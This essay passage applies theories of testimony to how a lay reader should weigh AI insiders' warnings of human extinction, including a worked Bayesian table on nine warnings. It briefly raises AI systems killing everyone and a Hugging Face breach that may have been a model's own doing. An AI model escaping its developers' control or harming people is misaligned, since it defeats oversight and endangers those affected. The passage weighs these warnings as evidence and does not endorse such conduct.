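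A reductionist would tell the newspaper reader to look for positive reasons to trust the speakers on each claim. She has good reasons to believe that many insiders are frightened and that Anthropic has no plan. People at rival companies said similar things, Hubinger's admission did not help his employer, and even Ball thinks they were sincere. (A strict reductionist would object that she learned all this from the news.) She has no comparable reason to accept the 10 percent figure. Morris, the visitor to Chicago, had tested strangers' directions many times, but nobody has, or could have, a record of correctly predicting human extinction. The best available substitute is to check the predictions Hubinger and his critics made about AI a few years ago. Until she has done that, a reductionist would tell her to suspend judgment on the number.

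An anti-reductionist would say that she may believe what she reads unless she has a defeater. She can accept at once that Hubinger puts the risk above 10 percent, which is all he said. If she is also entitled to adopt his estimate, she loses that entitlement once she learns that other experts, whom she is equally entitled to believe, give much lower figures. This leaves her close to where the reductionist did. But nobody disputes that Hubinger's team lacks a plan, so she can go on believing that without investigating him.

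### Looking for an authority

The preemption view applies only if she can find an authority. Hubinger probably knows far more about AI than she does. But as Keren argued about Al and Sue, being the better judge of two isn't enough. She also needs grounds for thinking that Hubinger has good reasons for his number, and his experience with present models may not give him any. Adopting his credence would make her more than 10 percent confident that AI will kill everyone within a decade, while adopting the superforecasters' would make her 0.38 percent confident that it will do so this century, and the preemption view gives her no way to choose between them. A preemptionist who finds no authority on the forecast should still defer on narrower questions, such as how the models got into Hugging Face.

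She may also feel that the idea is absurd. Coxon made it harder to take seriously when he said that the development of AI doesn't look so different from *The Terminator*, as CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* reports. Grundmann would let her test that feeling against logic, knowledge from other fields and the opinions of other experts. None of these rules out extinction in the way that arithmetic ruled out taking 4,000 pills an hour. Biology, if anything, makes extinction more plausible, since people have wiped out other species without intending to. History gives her a better reason for doubt, because prophets have often wrongly predicted the end of the world, though few of them were helping to build what they described. So the claim seems absurd mainly because it is unfamiliar, which is a poor reason to reject it but doesn't support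 it either.

### Weighing nine warnings

On the total evidence view, she can count everything, including her doubts, but she has to decide how much weight to give each warning. Suppose she thinks the danger is either serious, with a 20 percent chance of extinction, or slight, with a 0.1 percent chance. Before September she was 20 percent confident that it was serious, so her overall estimate of the risk was 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 4.1 percent.

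Zeteo's article collects warnings from nine insiders. Suppose each insider was twice as likely to give such a warning about a serious danger as about a slight one. One warning would then double the odds that the danger is serious, for example from 1:4 to 1:2. Nine independent warnings would multiply the odds by 2⁹, or 512.

| How she treats the nine warnings | Confidence that the danger is serious | Estimated risk of extinction |
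|---|---|---|
| As no evidence, because insiders would say this anyway | 20% | 4.1% |
| As one warning, because all nine share the same sources | 33% | 6.7% |
| As nine independent warnings | 99% | 20% |

The starting figures are invented, but the gap between the last two rows shows that she most needs to find out how independent the warnings are. The nine people worked at a few companies, probably read many of the same books, and several were replying to one another's posts. Their warnings are therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent warnings would be, though probably stronger than a single one, since some of the nine work on different problems. If Ball is completely right, the first row applies and she would go back to what she thought before September, which need not have been zero. She should also count the sceptics' opinions and ask how independent those are.

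### Thinking about it herself

Foley and Zagzebski would remind her that she can't consistently trust her own judgment while treating everyone else's as worthless. On Zagzebski's view, she has a reason to believe something if Hubinger believes it, but also a reason not to if LeCun doesn't. Elga's advice to give equally good judges equal weight doesn't help much either. Field's two groups, like Ann and Beth on abortion, disagree about a cluster of questions, including whether AI is more like a tool or an agent, so she can hardly decide who the good judges are without taking a side.

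Ball thinks the industry has taught people that they can't understand its work. If he is right, the reader may trust herself too little, a danger Karen Jones warned about. The reader doesn't need to know programming to see that a company should have a plan before it builds something its own staff think might kill everyone.

Someone who values intellectual autonomy would want her to try to understand the dispute, without expecting to settle it in an evening. She could start with one narrow question, such as whether the Hugging Face breach was mainly the model's doing or the engineers', and compare Mitchell's account with OpenAI's. If she searches online, she will do better using her own words than a headline's. She can also separate how large the risk is from how much risk is acceptable. Experts may know more about the size of the risk, but they have no special authority over how much is acceptable,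 which concerns everyone who would bear it. Coxon made a similar point when he said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

### What Clifford would ask of her

Hubinger does well on Clifford's tests of veracity, knowledge and judgment when he says that Anthropic has no plan. When he estimates the risk of extinction, he is more like Clifford's old whaler, who said how thick the ice was all the way to the Pole without having been there. Clifford would therefore say that someone who hears the warning has no right to believe the risk is above 10 percent. She has no more right to believe it is negligible, because the people who say so don't know either. If she passes the warning on, she should say that a senior researcher personally puts the risk above 10 percent, not that scientists have found a 10 percent chance of extinction.

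He would probably criticize the companies most harshly. If Coxon is right about what their staff believe, their leaders are like a shipowner who sails despite his surveyor's doubts about the hull because a rival is about to sail. The shipowner could at least have protected his passengers by staying in port, whereas an AI company that stops alone might only let a less careful one take the lead. That is a reason for rules that bind all the companies, but it doesn't make their AI any safer.

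The positions disagree mostly about how high the reader should put the risk. None justifies certainty that AI will kill everyone or that the warnings are nonsense, and all justify believing what insiders were in a position to observe. Each also gives her a reason to want people with no stake in the companies to examine their systems and publish the results, since she otherwise depends on insiders for most of the evidence. She can support that whether she puts the risk at 0.4 percent or 10 percent, just as a small doubt about a ship was enough to justify a survey. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, but only 30 percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Whether to support stopping also depends on what would be lost by it and whether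 other countries would stop too, which no theory of testimony can establish.
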